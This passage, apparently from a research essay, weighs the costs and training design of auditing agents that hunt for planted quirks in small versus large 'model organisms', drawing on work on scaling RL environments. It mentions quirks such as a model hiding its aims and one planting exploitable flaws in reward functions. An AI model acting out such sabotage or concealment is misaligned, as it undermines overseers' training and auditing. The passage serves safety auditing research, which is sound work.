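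Multi-fidelity estimation uses results from large organisms to correct estimates from small ones. If large organisms are easier to audit than real misaligned models, the corrected estimate of audit success will be too high, even if results from small and large organisms correlate perfectly.

### Training an agent is a different problem

Repeating an audit is much less useful for training an agent than for measuring one. A researcher measuring an agent wants a precise average, but training is meant to improve the agent on organisms it has never seen.

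Training also takes many more audits. Suppose an agent needs 100,000, an invented but plausible number for reinforcement learning. At 50 cents each, they cost $50,000. With 50 organisms, each would be audited 2,000 times, nearly a hundred times the best number for measurement. Using 1,000 organisms would reduce that to 100 audits each. They would add $8,000 at $8 each, the estimated cost of those used for introspection adapters.

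No published work appears to have trained an investigator agent by reinforcement learning on organisms with planted quirks. The adapters that learned to report quirks don't conduct investigations, and Pando's automated experiments changed an agent's code and prompts but not its weights. In the nearest example that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents to find prompts that elicit a harmful behavior. Those agents are told which behavior to elicit, whereas an auditor has to work out what the behavior is.

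The best available evidence therefore comes from agents trained on other tasks, such as using software tools or solving puzzles. These agents train in environments that each set a task and check whether the agent succeeded. An organism with a known quirk is an environment in this sense.

### How much the number of environments matters

An early demonstration came from Procgen, a set of 16 video games that OpenAI released in 2019. A program generates the levels, so researchers could train an agent on a fixed number of them and test it on new ones. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels, and sometimes had to train on as many as 10,000 before they performed as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

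Adding levels to a game is different from adding games, and more recent work on language models separates the two. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models, on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments respectively, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. Each environment generates problems that a program can check. More environments consistently led to better results on 50 environments that none of the models had trained on. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference.

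The thousands of topics in Diff Interpretation Tuning resemble thousands of problems from one environment, so this result supports adding new kinds of quirk rather than more organisms with the same kind.

It is harder to say how many kinds would be enough. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and the score rose more slowly after that. *EnvScaler* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on examples from different numbers of environments, and the first 20 helped most. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports improvements up to 85 environments at three model sizes. It also reports diminishing returns because the gain from 75 to 85 environments was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, but the last step added only 10 environments rather than 25.

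AuditBench's 14 quirks and the eight categories used for introspection adapters are at the low end of these ranges. The categories contain varied quirks, so eight may understate how diverse the quirks are. Still, evidence from other tasks suggests that an agent would benefit from dozens or hundreds of kinds of quirks.

Adding environments can also make an agent worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that work with images as well as text. Their success on familiar kinds of task peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. On unfamiliar kinds, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160. Every environment had 256 training samples, so the decline didn't come from dividing a fixed amount of training among more environments. A better choice of environments improved the results. A builder who adds quirks should therefore keep testing the agent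 on held-out kinds.

### Which environments teach the most

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examined which properties of a training environment help an agent in areas it wasn't trained on. Rich information about the current state and the need to plan seemed to matter more than realism. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more with simulated science tasks than training on more realistic household tasks did.

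Invented facts can also work. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to search for information about a fictional world, then tested them on other fictional worlds with entirely different facts. The agents did as well in new worlds of the same size as in the training world, and slightly worse in worlds ten times as large, so they had evidently learned to search instead of memorizing answers.

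That result is encouraging for artificial quirks, but the comparison has limits. Searching any fictional world takes the same skill, whereas finding a model with a submarine obsession may take quite different skills from finding one that hides its aims. Auditing agents can also succeed by noticing traces of how an organism was made.

The difficulty of the environments also matters. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a way to make existing environments harder. In all nine comparisons, fine-tuning on examples from the harder versions gave better results than fine-tuning on examples from the originals. *EnvHarness* (2026) found that environments aimed at the limit of a model's abilities helped more than the same number of untargeted ones. In that experiment, the model reused written skills and its weights did not change, so the result is weaker evidence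 about training.

However, an organism can be too hard to learn from. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used small models trained from scratch on puzzles, where researchers could calculate the best possible decision. Reinforcement learning taught a model a new action only if the model won at least once using that action. When the action was rare at the start, training made it rarer. Near the boundary between these two outcomes, the model in each training run learned the action either for every puzzle rule or for none.

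A simple calculation shows what this means for auditing. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent makes several attempts at the same task and learns from the difference between the better and worse ones. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to learn from. With a success rate of *p* and groups of eight attempts, the share of groups with mixed results is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

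At a success rate of 50%, 99% of groups are useful. The share falls to 40% at a success rate of 1 in 16, and to 8% at a success rate of 1%. Topics hidden behind a secret code would probably be at the low end of this range.

Better tools can help an auditing agent find a quirk it usually misses. One version of AuditBench's Anti-AI Regulation quirk makes the model skeptical of specific laws on AI. The agent found it in 1 of 16 audits with conversation alone, 8 of 16 with labeled features and 15 of 16 with the best text-based tools. The labeled features would be more useful for training the agent than the text-based tools, because an agent learns most from a task when it succeeds about half the time.

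Another option is to fine-tune the agent on successful audits before reinforcement learning. But *Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that this kind of warm-up made agents generalize worse to areas the warm-up data didn't cover, so the audits would need to cover many kinds of quirk.

### The case for many small organisms

One argument for small organisms is that variety seems to be what helps an agent handle new cases. If a builder leaves out a kind of quirk, the agent may fail to find it. Small models leave more money for more kinds of quirk, including some to hold back for testing.

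A builder can also reuse much of the work on a larger model later, since most of the cost is in the data. For example, they can develop 100 quirks on a small model, discard those that don't work, and train the rest on a 70-billion-parameter model for about $10 each.

Smaller organisms also make it cheaper to fix mistakes, such as the data fault after which AuditBench had to retrain half its suite. A builder can afford to vary the training recipe and rerun a preference-training stage, which would cost about 60 times as much per organism at 70 billion parameters as at 1 billion.

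Using a smaller organism can make audits substantially cheaper if the agent is also small. At Thinking Machines Lab's prices, with AuditBench's audit length and a 90% discount for repeated input, an agent built on Qwen3-8B would cost about 8 cents per audit, including training on the transcript. A 70-billion-parameter organism would add 14 cents, while an 8-billion-parameter one would add only about 2. The smaller organism would cut the total by more than half, saving about $12,000 over 100,000 audits.

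### The case for fewer, larger organisms

Some behaviors are beyond small models, so adding more small organisms can't make up for a lack of larger ones. One AuditBench quirk, Reward Wireheading, is planting exploitable flaws in reward functions, the code that scores an AI system during training. A model has to be able to write a working reward function before it can hide a flaw in one. If a small model's code never works, an auditing agent can't tell sabotage from incompetence. The problem is worse for long-term plans or careful lies, the behaviors auditors most need to find.

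A small organism may show such a behavior only crudely. An agent trained on crude versions could learn to look for obvious contradictions, then wrongly clear a larger model whose answers are consistent. Training on small organisms can also be misleading about how a behavior arises, as it was with insecure code.

The evidence for variety isn't a reason to use small models either. Introspection adapters did as well on AuditBench with 40% of the organisms, and the money saved on repetitive organisms could go toward a larger base model. Shenoy and colleagues considered model size more important than variety, though in their experiments the organism was also the auditor.

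Adapters also keep the added cost of a larger base model low. In the illustration above, $10,000 bought 47 organisms at 70 billion parameters. The same budget would buy about 50 at 14 billion, which is too small a gain to justify a base model one fifth the size.

The cost of the agent's tokens limits how much small organisms can save on audits. In an AuditBench audit, the agent costs about 36 cents and the organism 14, so even an organism that was free to run would lower the total by only 28%. The agent accounts for a larger share of the cost in Pando, because the targets have 2.6 billion parameters and Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to work out the targets' rules.

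Training an agent larger than 8 billion parameters has a similar effect. At the same prices, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B would cost about 51 cents per audit, so replacing a 70-billion-parameter organism with an 8-billion-parameter one would reduce the total from 65 cents to 53, or by 19%. A builder who wants a capable agent will spend most of the audit budget on the agent, and could save more by shortening its audits or dropping organisms on which it always succeeds or always fails.
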